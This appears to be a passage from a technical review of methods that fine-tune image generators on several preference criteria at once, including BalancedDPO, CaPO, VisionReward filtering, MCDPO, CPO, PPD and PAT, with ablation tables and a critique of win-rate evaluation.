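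This design handles ties inconsistently. When the vote is 2-2, the formula gives a label of zero, which would remove the pair from training. Under the accompanying text, however, the second image wins whenever the first lacks a majority, so the order of the images would decide a tie. If the four votes were independent coin flips, 37.5% of pairs would be tied. The real rate is probably lower, because the scorers tend to agree.

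BalancedDPO also changes Diffusion-DPO by replacing the reference model with the current generator every 100 steps of its 2,000-step training. Each replacement resets all margins to zero and restores the gradients to full strength. The generator can therefore move much further from the original model than it could with a fixed reference. Even a soft label would no longer limit the total movement, because the margin could grow by another ln 2 after each replacement.

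For the evaluation, each generator made five images per prompt. Each scorer then compared the best of one generator's five with the best of the other's. The table gives win rates against the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts from Pick-a-Pic:

| Source of the training labels | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices (Diffusion-DPO) | 71% | 57% | 56% | 53% |
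| HPS | 90% | 49% | 57% | 14% |
| CLIP | 11% | 58% | 59% | 63% |
| PickScore | 80% | 58% | 44% | 48% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 52% | 27% | 56% | 58% |
| One scorer at random per step | 84% | 56% | 49% | 38% |
| Sum of raw scores | 70% | 32% | 54% | 54% |
| Sum of standardised scores | 84% | 43% | 60% | 62% |
| Majority vote | 85% | 78% | 64% | 69% |

The majority vote has the highest win rate in every column except HPS. A generator trained on labels from HPS alone beat the untuned model on beauty for only 14% of prompts, so it improved on HPS at the expense of beauty.

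Raw scores do poorly because the aesthetic predictor's scores vary the most. It therefore determines most of the labels, and the results resemble those of training on its labels alone. An earlier version of the paper, *BALANCEDDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), reports standard deviations of 0.105 for the aesthetic predictor, 0.046 for CLIP, 0.013 for HPS and 0.009 for PickScore on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

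The row for raw scores adds up scores before choosing a label, so it does not test the argument about cancelling gradients. The closest test is the row in which a random scorer sets the label at each step, which on average gives the same gradient as adding up four equally weighted losses. The majority vote beat the random scorer on all four scores, by 1 point on HPS and by 15 to 31 points on the others. This supports voting in this setup, although both methods ran for a fixed number of steps and soft labels give a weaker training signal.

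Some of the other results are hard to explain. The generator trained on PickScore's labels lost to the untuned model on PickScore itself. The generator trained on the majority vote beat the CLIP-trained generator on CLIP by 20 points, although CLIP had only one of the four votes. Also on CLIP, the generator trained on standardised scores lost to the untuned model, which lost to Diffusion-DPO, which lost to the generator trained on standardised scores. Win rates over many prompts can form a cycle like this, but such results make the differences between rows less trustworthy.

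A second ablation separates the vote from the changing reference model:

| Labels | Reference model | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single source | Fixed (Diffusion-DPO) | 71% | 57% | 56% | 53% | 59% |
| Majority vote | Fixed | 63% | 61% | 47% | 54% | 56% |
| Single source | Replaced | 82% | 62% | 46% | 43% | 59% |
| Majority vote | Replaced | 85% | 78% | 64% | 69% | 74% |

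With a fixed reference model, voting did slightly worse than Diffusion-DPO on average. The table does not support Tamboli and colleagues' claim that both partial versions outperform Diffusion-DPO. Only the combination did clearly better, so the main result is evidence for the two changes together.

On SDXL, the full method beat the untuned model on 98% of Pick-a-Pic prompts when scored by HPS and 88% when scored by CLIP, but only 44% when scored for beauty. Diffusion-DPO did worse on all three, with 21% for beauty. Voting thus reduced the harm to beauty on these prompts but didn't remove it, as expected when three scorers can overrule the fourth.

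The win rates also make the changes look larger than they are. According to the 2025 version, BalancedDPO raised the average HPS score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.2708 to 0.2745, an increase of 0.28 standard deviations. Average PickScore rose from 0.1897 to 0.1899, about 0.02 standard deviations. A small improvement can produce a high win rate if it occurs on most prompts.

Choosing the best image separately for each scorer also lets a generator win on both fidelity and beauty without making a single picture that is good at both. For example, one of its five bicycle pictures might be accurate and another beautiful. The training labels came from the same scorers used in the evaluation, so the evaluation cannot show whether people would prefer the new images.

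### CaPO: pairs from two frontiers

Lee and colleagues' method, CaPO (calibrated preference optimisation), chooses its pairs from 16 generated images per prompt, across 100,000 prompts. It scores the images with MPS, VQAscore and VILA, converts the scores to calibrated win rates and compares the images on all three at once.

The upper Pareto frontier contains the images that no other image dominates, and the lower frontier contains those that dominate no other image. CaPO draws the winner from the upper frontier and the loser from the lower one, after removing duplicates. In an invented example with four images and two criteria, the frontiers are:

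| Image | Win rate on fidelity | Win rate on beauty | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.4 | Upper |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.9 | Upper |
| R | 0.6 | 0.1 | Lower |
| S | 0.1 | 0.6 | Lower |

P dominates R, and Q dominates S. But CaPO can also pair P with S, although S is more beautiful than P, or Q with R, although R is more faithful than Q. Drawing from the two frontiers therefore reduces the number of conflicting pairs but does not eliminate them.

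The frontiers can also be large. If the three scores were unrelated, an average of about 6.5 of the 16 images would be on the upper frontier, and as many on the lower one. The image with the highest beauty score is on the upper frontier even if it does not match the prompt.

The loss limits how much each pair can teach:

loss = (difference in average win rate - β × difference in implicit reward)²

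This is IPO with a different target for each pair. In the example, P and S average 0.65 and 0.35, so the target is 0.30. When two images have nearly equal averages, the target is near zero, so training brings their implicit rewards closer together. A conflicting pair like A and B would have little effect, whereas a majority label would push the images apart without limit.

Lee and colleagues compared frontier selection with two alternatives. The first adds up the calibrated win rates and pairs the image with the highest total against the one with the lowest. The second merges three generators, each tuned on one score. They tried all three approaches with the DPO, IPO and CaPO losses. Each cell gives the win rates against the untuned generator on general preference, fidelity and beauty, in that order:

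| Loss and method | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, sum | 57.2 / 52.1 / 71.9 | 55.3 / 52.8 / 55.0 |
| DPO, merged generators | 56.5 / 52.2 / 74.3 | 56.1 / 54.7 / 63.4 |
| DPO, frontiers | 58.1 / 52.9 / 78.6 | 56.7 / 53.2 / 68.7 |
| IPO, sum | 57.4 / 51.1 / 66.8 | 54.1 / 53.9 / 58.9 |
| IPO, merged generators | 55.4 / 52.0 / 70.3 | 55.6 / 53.5 / 60.4 |
| IPO, frontiers | 57.8 / 52.0 / 74.4 | 55.5 / 54.6 / 64.7 |
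| CaPO, sum | 61.2 / 52.5 / 75.0 | 57.8 / 54.3 / 57.0 |
| CaPO, merged generators | 59.4 / 52.8 / 77.6 | 59.4 / 54.9 / 67.6 |
| CaPO, frontiers | 61.2 / 54.6 / 79.2 | 59.0 / 55.7 / 69.3 |

Frontier selection beat the sum in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other. It gained 4 to 14 points on beauty and 0.4 to 2.1 points on fidelity. The SDXL tests used about 1,600 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the individual fidelity gains are uncertain. Their consistency across losses and generators is better evidence than any one of them. Merging generators was a stronger alternative than the sum and slightly beat frontier selection in three cases on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

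The comparison does not show why frontier selection works better. Summing the scores always gives the same two images for a prompt, whereas frontier selection can draw many different pairs. This greater variety could explain part of the gain even if conflicting pairs did no harm. In addition, the same three scorers selected the training pairs and evaluated the results.

CaPO also gives each noise level its own weight in the loss. On SDXL, replacing the best weighting with a constant one lowered the three win rates from 61.2%, 54.6% and 79.2% to 56.5%, 51.8% and 70.8%. The weighting therefore mattered more than frontier selection, although it is unrelated to how the criteria are combined. All three losses in the appendix use the weighting, so it should not bias the comparison between them.

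CaPO's loss itself helped when Lee and colleagues trained on one score at a time. With VILA's labels, CaPO scored 83.1% on beauty and 49.6% on fidelity, compared with 81.8% and 46.4% for DPO, so the finite target gave slightly more beauty and reduced fidelity less. IPO scored 48.5% on fidelity, between the two, but only 76.1% on beauty.

The CaPO paper also compares CaPO with Diffusion-DPO trained on human choices. For CaPO, SDXL generated the training images from Pick-a-Pic's prompts, and PickScore labelled them. CaPO had higher average scores than Diffusion-DPO on all four scorers. Using the DPO loss on the same generated images gave an average VQAscore of 0.825, below the 0.834 from human choices and almost the same as untuned SDXL's 0.826. Training on PickScore's labels therefore raised PickScore, but it improved fidelity only when the loss also changed.

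The most independent evidence comes from prompt-following benchmarks. With all three scorers and frontier selection, CaPO raised the GenEval score from 0.55 to 0.59 for SDXL and from 0.68 to 0.71 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. On SDXL, counting improved most, from 0.39 to 0.48, while the score for object position stayed at 0.15. Lee and colleagues do not report GenEval results for the summed scores, so these gains cannot be attributed to the selection of pairs.

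### VisionReward: keep only pairs without a conflict

Xu and colleagues apply dominance more strictly. VisionReward scores each image under five headings, and a pair enters training only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser under every heading. For example, the winner can be more beautiful and equally faithful. Xu and colleagues then train on the remaining pairs with the ordinary Diffusion-DPO loss.

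They tested the filter on CogVideoX-5B, a video generator, where VisionReward uses nine headings. Ordinary selection by total score gave 5,270 pairs, of which 1,456 had a conflict. Selection by dominance gave 5,028 pairs, none with a conflict. To obtain similar numbers, they required a lead of 0.8 in total score for ordinary selection and 0.6 for dominance. The table shows some of the resulting scores, as measured by VisionReward:

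| Training pairs | Prompt fidelity | Quality | Movement | Preservation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 1.733 | 0.660 | 0.053 | 0.653 | 4.303 |
| Ordinary selection | 1.697 | 0.680 | 0.034 | 0.741 | 4.515 |
| Dominance | 1.766 | 0.688 | 0.042 | 0.721 | 4.573 |

Ordinary selection improved the overall score but lowered fidelity. Dominance selection raised fidelity and made the overall gain 27% larger, even though its winners led by less in total score. But movement still fell below the untuned generator's level. Removing conflicting pairs does not guarantee that every criterion improves, because other changes during training can affect a criterion on which winners and losers barely differ.

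The filter also helped with MaPO, the pairwise method that needs no reference model. The overall score fell from 4.303 to 4.295 with ordinary selection and rose to 4.321 with dominance. The differences are small, and VisionReward both selected the pairs and scored the results.

A stricter definition of dominance did not help. Xu and colleagues also required the winner to be at least as good on each narrower aspect, or on each yes-or-no question, again with about 5,000 pairs. The overall score was 4.573 with headings, 4.539 with aspects and 4.514 with single questions, which is no better than ordinary selection. More comparisons give scoring errors more chances to exclude a useful pair, and the lower thresholds needed to keep 5,000 pairs also let in pairs where the winner led by less.

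For images, they generated eight pictures for each of 63,165 prompts with SDXL and trained it on the pairs that passed the filter. They compared the result with training on a similar number of pairs chosen by HPSv2 or by people:

| Source of the pairs | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 22.25 | 0.282 | 5.463 | 0.273 |
| Human choices | 22.45 | 0.286 | 5.511 | 0.279 |
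| HPSv2 | 22.58 | 0.292 | 5.599 | 0.277 |
| VisionReward with dominance | 22.61 | 0.289 | 5.612 | 0.279 |

VisionReward's pairs gave the highest or joint highest score in every column except HPSv2. This comparison changed both the scorer and the filter, so only the video experiment tests the filter separately.

### What discarding pairs costs

Each prompt in the image experiment had eight images, which form 28 pairs, so there were about 1.76 million pairs in total. Xu and colleagues kept 760,000, or 43%, and only 96 prompts lost all their pairs. If the five scores were unrelated and never tied, only one pair in 16 would pass. The much higher share suggests that the scores often rise and fall together or are often equal.

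A developer who generates images and scores them automatically can replace discarded pairs by generating more, but human judgements are more expensive to replace. In MHP, the dataset used to train MPS, at least a fifth of pairs have different winners on two of the criteria, and requiring agreement on all of them would discard more pairs.

Scoring errors make the filter discard more pairs. Suppose one image really is better on all five criteria, and each score ranks the pair correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. All five scores are right for only 33% of such pairs, so the filter discards most of the pairs it should keep. The kept labels are very reliable, however, because all five scores are wrong for only 3 pairs in 10,000. Dominance may therefore improve training partly by removing labelling errors as well as conflicts. A developer could keep some of the lost pairs by ignoring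 deficits smaller than a scorer's usual error.

In every kept pair, the winner is at least as good as the loser on all criteria, so any positive weights would rank the pair correctly or as a tie. The pairs therefore don't show how much beauty people would give up for a more faithful picture, and adding more pairs of this kind wouldn't help. Training still settles this trade-off indirectly, through the size of the differences in the kept pairs. If winners lead by a wide margin on beauty and are usually tied on fidelity, the generator will mostly learn to make beautiful pictures.

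The conflicting pairs are the ones that show how people make this trade-off, provided that somebody has collected overall votes on them. A soft label of 55% for B would pull the bicycle pair's margin toward 0.20, a much weaker preference than a majority label would produce. The generator would still have to learn about the door, the light and the detail from a single number.

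## Train one generator with the criteria kept apart

A generator can learn from conflicting judgements if it receives them as an input. It then learns which picture to make when someone asks for beauty or for fidelity, but someone has to specify what to ask for.

### MCDPO gives the generator the outcomes

In MCDPO (multi-reward conditional DPO), the method from *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, the developer records for each pair whether the first image wins (+1), ties (0) or loses (-1) on every criterion. This list is the outcome vector. For the bicycle pair, in the order fidelity, beauty and detail, it is

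- B against A: (-1, +1, +1)
- A against B: (+1, -1, -1)

In the experiments, the vector has five entries: the human choice recorded in Pick-a-Pic and one each from the LAION aesthetic predictor, CLIP, HPSv2 and PickScore. The developers sort each scorer's values into 100 bins and count two images in the same bin as a tie. The vector reaches the generator as words, such as "win tie", through added layers that also take in the prompt and the unfinished image.

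Training has two stages. At first only the added layers learn, using the ordinary denoising loss on winners, so that the generator begins to respond to the words. Then all the weights learn from preference pairs. Write s(x | v) for the implicit reward of image x when the generator receives outcome vector v. The loss for the bicycle pair is

loss = -log sigmoid(s(B | v) - s(A | v)) - log sigmoid(s(A | -v) - s(B | -v))

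where v is the vector for B against A, and -v reverses every sign. The first term teaches the generator to favour B when the vector asks for a loss on fidelity and wins on beauty and detail. The second teaches it to favour A when the vector asks for the opposite.

Swapping the two images only swaps the two terms, so this loss treats neither image as the overall winner. The human choice is another entry in the vector. The symmetry also protects the generator from learning a general bias towards green doors. A change that favours B regardless of the vector raises the first margin and lowers the second, so its effects on the loss cancel when the margins are equal.

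### What the formula models

The argument for MCDPO starts from a modified Bradley-Terry formula, which multiplies each difference in utility by its own sign:

P(first image beats second, given the outcomes) = sigmoid(sum of weight × sign of difference × difference)

A number multiplied by its own sign is never negative, so neither is the total. With all weights set to 1, the bicycle pair gives 2.20 + 0.41 + 0.85 = 3.46, or a 97% probability that B beats A. Swapping the images also gives 3.46, so the probability that A beats B is 97% too.

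These two probabilities cannot both be the share of people who would choose an image. They have different conditions, and each describes how clearly one image fits a stated outcome better than the other. It is sensible to teach a generator this, but the formula no longer models people's overall choice. The result for these three criteria would be the same if the vote for B had been 5% or 95% instead of 55%.

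The MCDPO paper also claims that, at the optimum, the implicit reward equals the weighted and signed sum of the criteria's utilities. The proof relies on the standard DPO result, which requires votes to split in Bradley-Terry proportions. In MCDPO, the developer calculates the vector from the pair, so the image that fits the vector always wins. As with a single vote, the loss has no finite best margin. The weights also don't appear in the training loss, so training cannot recover them.

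Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the generator separates the criteria. One test found that it does, but only weakly. The implicit reward for a criterion correctly ranked 66.2% of pairs on the aesthetic predictor, 61.7% on PickScore, 59.4% on CLIP, 58.7% on human choice and 55.0% on HPSv2, where guessing gives 50%.

### Hide some criteria during training

If the generator always receives the full vector, it can reduce the loss by learning only the easiest criterion. For example, if beauty alone produces a margin of 3, the gradient shrinks from 0.50 to 0.047 and fidelity gets almost no training. MCDPO prevents this by randomly changing entries to "tie", 15% of the time for CLIP and 20% for the other three scorers. It always leaves the human choice visible.

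The developers tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, counting how often each scorer preferred the tuned generator's image to the untuned one's. Removing random hiding raised the win rate on beauty from 91.8% to 96.0% but lowered it on CLIP from 57.6% to 49.2%. The average over six scorers fell by only about one point, so the loss of fidelity is hard to see from the average alone.

The protection comes from hiding the other criteria. When the developers varied only how often they hid CLIP's own entry, CLIP's win rate stayed between 57.2% and 57.8%.

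### Ask for wins when making a picture

To make a picture, MCDPO adapts classifier-free guidance:

estimate used = losing estimate + w × (winning estimate - losing estimate)

For the winning estimate, the generator receives the prompt and the word "win" for the chosen criteria. For the losing estimate, it receives "lose" and no prompt. A user can ask for wins on everything or only on some criteria, without any new training:

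| Request | Aesthetic | CLIP | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win on all five | 91.8% | 57.6% | 93.4% |
| Win on beauty only | 95.8% | 49.3% | 79.1% |
| Win on CLIP only | 76.5% | 59.0% | 85.1% |
| Win on all, with a tie on beauty for the first 25 of 50 steps | 90.6% | 59.6% | 91.2% |

The controls work, but they are not independent. Asking for CLIP alone raises the CLIP win rate by only 1.4 points, and the images still beat the untuned generator's on beauty about three-quarters of the time. The last row does better on CLIP because the early steps determine the picture's structure, and the beauty criterion doesn't interfere with those steps.

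The user, or a developer who sets a default, therefore chooses the trade-off. Asking for a win on every criterion also involves a trade-off, because the generator often cannot achieve every win at once. How it then balances the criteria depends on training details such as how often each criterion was hidden.

### MCDPO against filtered pairs

The most useful comparison gives every method the same number of pairs, 18% of Pick-a-Pic v2 or about 180,000. All figures are win rates against untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the last column is the average that the paper prints:

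| Training | PickScore | Aesthetic | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | MPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 75.1 | 62.6 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 62.6 | 68.1 | 66.7 |
| DPO, conflict-free pairs | 83.6 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 62.8 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| MCDPO, random pairs | 86.2 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 57.6 | 82.9 | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| DPO, conflicting pairs | 62.0 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 56.4 | 56.6 | 61.9 | 59.0 |
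| MCDPO, conflicting pairs | 85.2 | 83.2 | 89.4 | 56.0 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 77.0 |

MCDPO's six columns average 81.4, slightly more than the printed figure. The last two rows are the best evidence for the method. Training only on conflicting pairs lowers ordinary DPO's score by about eight points and MCDPO's by about four, which leaves MCDPO 18 points ahead. The test called for a winner on every criterion, and no training pair had one. Random hiding reduces this difference between training and test, because a pair whose winner loses on one criterion sometimes appears with that loss hidden.

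The case for MCDPO over filtering is much weaker. Removing the conflicting pairs gains 12 of the nearly 15 points that separate ordinary DPO from MCDPO. Filtered DPO is also better on CLIP, by 62.8% to 57.6%, so on this evidence it is the better choice for a developer who cares most about fidelity. MCDPO leads by 3.7 points on ImageReward and 0.1 points on MPS, neither of which supplied training labels. Its practical advantage is that it can use almost any pair. The filter discards 82% of the data, so a developer who filters needs more than five times as many scored pairs for a training set of the same size.

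Part of MCDPO's lead over ordinary DPO comes from its added layers, extra training stage and guidance, not from separating the criteria. The same network trained with only the human choice in the vector averaged 73.5%, about seven points above the 66.7% for ordinary DPO on the same labels. Adding the other four criteria raised the average by about eight more points.

This one-criterion version won 46.8% of comparisons on CLIP. A version trained on CLIP's labels alone won 49.3%, whereas ordinary DPO with those labels won 58.5%. Conditioning the generator therefore seems to reduce fidelity somewhat by itself. One possible cause is the guidance formula, which strengthens both the prompt and the requested wins with a single factor, w. In a variant with a separate factor for each, increasing the factor for the requested wins from 1 to 7.5 raised the average win rate from 74.5% to 79.8%.

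MCDPO's gain on beauty, its largest, also needs careful interpretation. In the training data, the aesthetic predictor's scores have a correlation of only 0.01 with the choices Pick-a-Pic's users made.

People preferred MCDPO's images in a small test. Evaluators ranked the output of five generators based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 100 prompts. MCDPO's mean rank was 2.14, ahead of 2.90 for DSPO (another preference method), 2.98 for Diffusion-KTO, 3.28 for Diffusion-DPO and 3.70 for the untuned model. The mean ranks add up correctly, but the reported shares of first places total only 79%, so the mean ranks are more reliable. The test did not include filtered DPO.

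On SDXL, MCDPO used 3% of the pairs and averaged 70.7% on Pick-a-Pic's prompts, compared with 64.0% for Diffusion-DPO trained on all of them. MCDPO again did worse on CLIP, with 58.2% compared with Diffusion-DPO's 61.2%.

### Merge separately trained copies

Instead of putting all the criteria into one training run, a developer can train one copy of the generator per criterion and then combine the weights:

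merged weight = reference weight + sum over copies of share × (copy's weight - reference weight)

Suppose one weight in the reference model is 1.00. Training on fidelity raises it to 1.10, and training on beauty lowers it to 0.96. With equal shares, the merged weight is 1.03, and with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, it is 1.072. The developer can choose the shares after training and change them at any time, or let each user choose. This method requires a full training run for every criterion.

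Merging is approximate because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so half of each weight change may not produce half of each effect. Training separate copies also doesn't prevent the problem with conflicting pairs, because the merged model still picks up the green door from the copy trained on beauty.

The MCDPO paper tests merging with five copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one for each entry in the outcome vector. It reports an average win rate of 63.8% for the merged model, but the six columns in the same row average 65.5%. The five separate copies average between 63.3% and 66.7%. The merged model ranks below four of them by the reported average, but below only the copy trained on human choices by the recalculated one. In either case, merging did not improve on ordinary DPO.

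Merging copies that use the conditional network made results worse. Four of those copies averaged between 73.5% and 75.4% separately, but the merged model averaged 63.1% and had a win rate of only 32.3% on CLIP. Lee and colleagues got better results when they merged generators tuned on three scores, so how well merging works depends heavily on which copies are merged.

### Complex Preference Optimization learns from single paintings

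A pair is not strictly necessary either, because one picture can have both good and bad features. In *Beyond Binary Preference*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this fact in Complex Preference Optimization (CPO), their method for paintings.

They worked with painting experts to build a five-level tree of criteria. The top level covers composition, colour relationships, light and shadow, brushwork and texture, edges, perspective and space, and shape and form. The bottom level contains 246 pairs of positive and negative attributes, and which ones apply depends on the painting. For example, a circular composition is a positive attribute, but only a circular composition can have the fault of a closed circle with nothing to break its shape.

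An automated agent used the tree to label 10,277 paintings. Ten people checked 100 of the paintings and found 88.7% of the labelled attributes in the pictures, ranging from 82.0% for shape and form to 96.2% for colour. This check doesn't cover attributes the agent missed.

Training again has two stages. Meng and colleagues first fine-tune an auxiliary model on the paintings, with the prompt and all the labels as its input. Then they add noise to a painting and use the auxiliary model to calculate two targets:

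winner target = (1 - ω) × estimate(negative attributes) + ω × estimate(prompt, positive attributes)

loser target = (1 - ω) × estimate(no input) + ω × estimate(prompt, positive and negative attributes)

They set ω to 2. If the two estimates for one entry of the noise are 0.50 and 0.53 in the first line, the winner target is 0.56. If they are 0.50 and 0.51 in the second line, the loser target is 0.52. The generator then trains with the Diffusion-DPO loss, using these targets in place of the true noise. It receives only the prompt, so users don't have to list any attributes.

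This loss has an unusual property. Both errors concern the same estimate for the same noisy painting, so the squares of that estimate cancel, which leaves

margin = 2 × scale × (generator's estimate - reference estimate) · (winner target - loser target)

Here the scale is the factor βTω from the Diffusion-DPO loss, where ω differs from the ω above. Suppose the reference estimate is 0.51. Moving the generator's estimate to 0.56 hits the winner target exactly, but moving it to 0.60 gives a larger margin and a lower loss, so nothing makes the generator stop at the target.

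Meng and colleagues observed unstable training and attribute it to the push away from the loser, which grows as the pull toward the winner shrinks. Their stabilised version keeps the direction of the push but makes it the same size as the pull, so both vanish when the estimate reaches the winner target. They report that training became more than ten times faster, although the final results changed little.

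The agent that labelled the training data also counted the negative attributes in the new images:

| Generator | Negative attributes per image | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 5.84 | 0.1963 | 0.2646 |
| SDXL with DPO | 5.79 | 0.2080 | 0.2906 |
| SDXL with stabilised CPO | 5.18 | 0.2083 | 0.3039 |
| FLUX | 5.12 | 0.2005 | 0.2853 |
| FLUX with DPO | 4.40 | 0.2113 | 0.3210 |
| FLUX with CPO | 3.78 | 0.2113 | 0.3212 |

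CPO removes about 0.6 more faults per image than DPO on both generators. On FLUX, the general scorers give the two methods almost the same scores. But ten people with training in art or design compared images on each of the seven top criteria, and they chose CPO's image over DPO's 84.1% of the time on FLUX. On SDXL, where both versions also used an extra model for guidance, they chose CPO's image 63.5% of the time.

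An ablation on SDXL suggests that most of the benefit comes from keeping the seven top criteria apart, and only a small part from the finer detail in the tree. When Meng and colleagues averaged the seven criteria into one score, the images had 5.84 negative attributes, the same as without tuning. With a separate win or loss for each criterion, the count fell to 5.27, and with the full set of attributes it fell to 5.18.

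The auxiliary model may be part of the reason. Adding the negative attributes to its prompt raised the overlap between those attributes and the ones the agent found in its images only from 0.40 to 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match. The model seems to have learned little about what the faults look like, so the loser target can't give the generator much information about them.

With CPO, the experts who write the tree decide what counts as good, and the user has no say. Their seven top criteria all concern the craft of painting, so a perfectly painted green door would not count as a fault.

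### PPD conditions the generator on a user

MCDPO's users have to know which criteria they care about. In *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead infer this from pictures the user chose before. Their method, PPD, gives a vision-language model four of a user's past preference pairs and takes a list of numbers from inside the network as a description of that user. The generator, Stable Cascade, receives this description through added layers, and PPD trains only these layers.

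The loss is Diffusion-DPO's, except that the tuned copy also receives the user's description. Each user therefore has a separate implicit reward, so one person's vote for A and another's for B no longer have to pull a single reward in opposite directions. This works only if the descriptions differ between users. In a check with 300 users, a small classifier's top 16 guesses included the right person 90% of the time.

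Dang and colleagues first tested the method on three artificial users, each of whom always follows one scorer. The description was simply (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1):

| Generator | CLIP | Aesthetic | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Cascade, untuned | 31.97 | 5.33 | 23.87 |
| Diffusion-DPO on human choices | 32.48 | 5.46 | 25.96 |
| PPD, with the matching user | 32.66 | 5.92 | 27.51 |
| A separate model for each scorer | 32.96 | 6.42 | 28.61 |

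A single PPD model achieves 54% to 77% of the improvement that separate models do. It also accepts mixtures it never saw in training, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0), and each score rises with its share of the mixture. Used this way, PPD also keeps the criteria apart and lets whoever sets the mixture choose the trade-off.

The test on real people used 277 Pick-a-Pic users from the training data and 192 new ones. GPT-4o received four of a user's past choices and predicted which of two new images that user would prefer. Dang and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and discarded inconsistent answers. GPT-4o's predictions matched users' real choices 83% of the time.

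PPD's images beat those of untuned Stable Cascade in 83% of comparisons for known users, 78% for new users and 81% overall, although the paper's abstract gives 76%. Training on Pick-a-Pic can also make images better for everyone, so a comparison with an untuned model doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from matching each user's taste.

### Fit the weights per user and leave the generator alone

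Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, also use logistic regression to fit criterion weights to overall choices, but they fit separate weights for each person. Their method, PAT, does not train the generator.

Two people who weight the criteria differently can prefer different images in the bicycle pair. This example uses the margins from the votes as the score differences. The first person gives fidelity a weight of 1 and the other two criteria 0.3 each. Her total is 2.20 - 0.12 - 0.26 = 1.82 in favour of A, so she chooses A with a probability of 86%. The second person gives fidelity 0.2 and the other two criteria 1 each. His total is 0.44 - 0.41 - 0.85 = -0.82, so he chooses A with a probability of 31%.

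To find suitable criteria, the researchers had a vision-language model check 50,000 images for about 512 visual attributes, such as art style and mood. A second network compressed the answers into 50 dimensions, because few users make enough choices to fit hundreds of weights. A third network learned to score new images on each dimension. It also learned to score chosen images higher on every dimension, so the 50 scores partly overlap.

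Each user's weights are a shared average plus a personal deviation, with a penalty on large deviations. Someone with few recorded choices therefore stays close to the average taste. Bai and colleagues alternate between fitting the weights and improving the scores. They tested the result on 50 held-out choices from each of 631 active Pick-a-Pic users:

| Version | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
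| Full method | 77.1% |
| Without the shared average in the joint fit | 76.7% |
| Without improving the scores | 74.7% |
| Same weights for everyone | 69.5% |
| Same weights for everyone, scores not improved | 65.9% |

Personal weights add almost eight points over shared ones, which supports the idea that much of the disagreement about images comes from stable differences between people. The fitted weights are less trustworthy than the predictions. Bai and colleagues tested artificial users whose true weights on five scorers were known. For one user, the true weight on PickScore was 0.22 but the fitted weight was 0.44, and the aesthetic predictor's true weight of 0.11 was fitted as zero. Predictions for that kind of user were still about 90% correct, because overlapping scorers can substitute for each other.

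To make an image, PAT adjusts the random noise that the generator starts from. It generates an image, calculates how a small change in the noise would change the user's total score, moves the noise in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this 30 times. With 30 denoising steps per image, that is 900 steps instead of 30, plus the gradient calculations.

GPT-5.5 wrote a profile of each user's taste from ten past choices, then used it to compare each method's images with those of untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5. PAT won 63.0% of comparisons, the researchers' own reproduction of PPD won 58.5%, and adding a written profile to the prompt won 55.7%. The comparison with PPD is uneven because PPD used four past choices per user, while PAT used all those available for training, more than 60 for most users.

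PAT's gain appears to come from matching the user's taste. The general scorers rated its images higher between 45% and 52% of the time, which shows no overall improvement in quality. The user's past choices set the trade-off between criteria, so the user never has to name one. But the total is still a weighted sum, so a high enough score for beauty can make up for an error like the green door.

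## Check each criterion after training

A developer gives the tuned and untuned generators the same new prompts and compares the two images for each prompt. A criterion's win rate is the share of prompts for which the tuned generator's image is better on that criterion. People or a scorer can judge the images, and most published win rates come from scorers.

### What a win rate leaves out

A win rate doesn't measure the size of each win or loss. Suppose the tuned generator scores 0.05 higher on 90 of 100 prompts and 0.05 lower on the other ten. Its win rate is 90%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.05 means 51.2% of people would choose the image. Over all 100 prompts, people would therefore choose the tuned generator's image only 51% of the time. If each of the ten losses were a full point, that share would drop to 49% and the average score would fall, while the win rate stayed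 at 90%.

Published results show the same problem. In their 2026 paper on Pareto frontiers, Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on HP, their own scorer, which rates an image without reading the prompt. They then compared the tuned generator with the untuned one on the 1,632 Parti-Prompts. ICT, another of their scorers, measures how much of the prompt the image shows. The intervals come from applying the formula in the next section to the win rates.

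| Scorer | Win rate | 95% interval | Mean, untuned | Mean, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP (used in training) | 90.3% | 88.8% to 91.7% | 0.7754 | 0.7776 |
| ICT | 52.5% | 50.0% to 54.9% | 0.8965 | 0.8976 |
| CLIP | 44.3% | 41.9% to 46.7% | 0.3372 | 0.3538 |
| HPS | 57.3% | 54.9% to 59.7% | 0.2856 | 0.2809 |

The 90% win rate on HP comes with an increase of only 0.0022 in the mean. The four win rates average 61%, which hides the loss on CLIP. In the last two rows, the model that wins more comparisons has the lower mean. This can happen when a few large changes outweigh many small ones, but the CLIP row may also reflect a difference in measurement. Every tuned version in the paper has a mean CLIP score between 0.350 and 0.356, including one that wins only 37% of comparisons on CLIP.

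A developer should report the average change next to each win rate, in a unit that readers can interpret. For a Bradley-Terry score, the developer can convert the change into the predicted share of people who would choose the tuned generator's image. For other scores, the developer can divide the change by the standard deviation of the scores among the untuned generator's images for one prompt.

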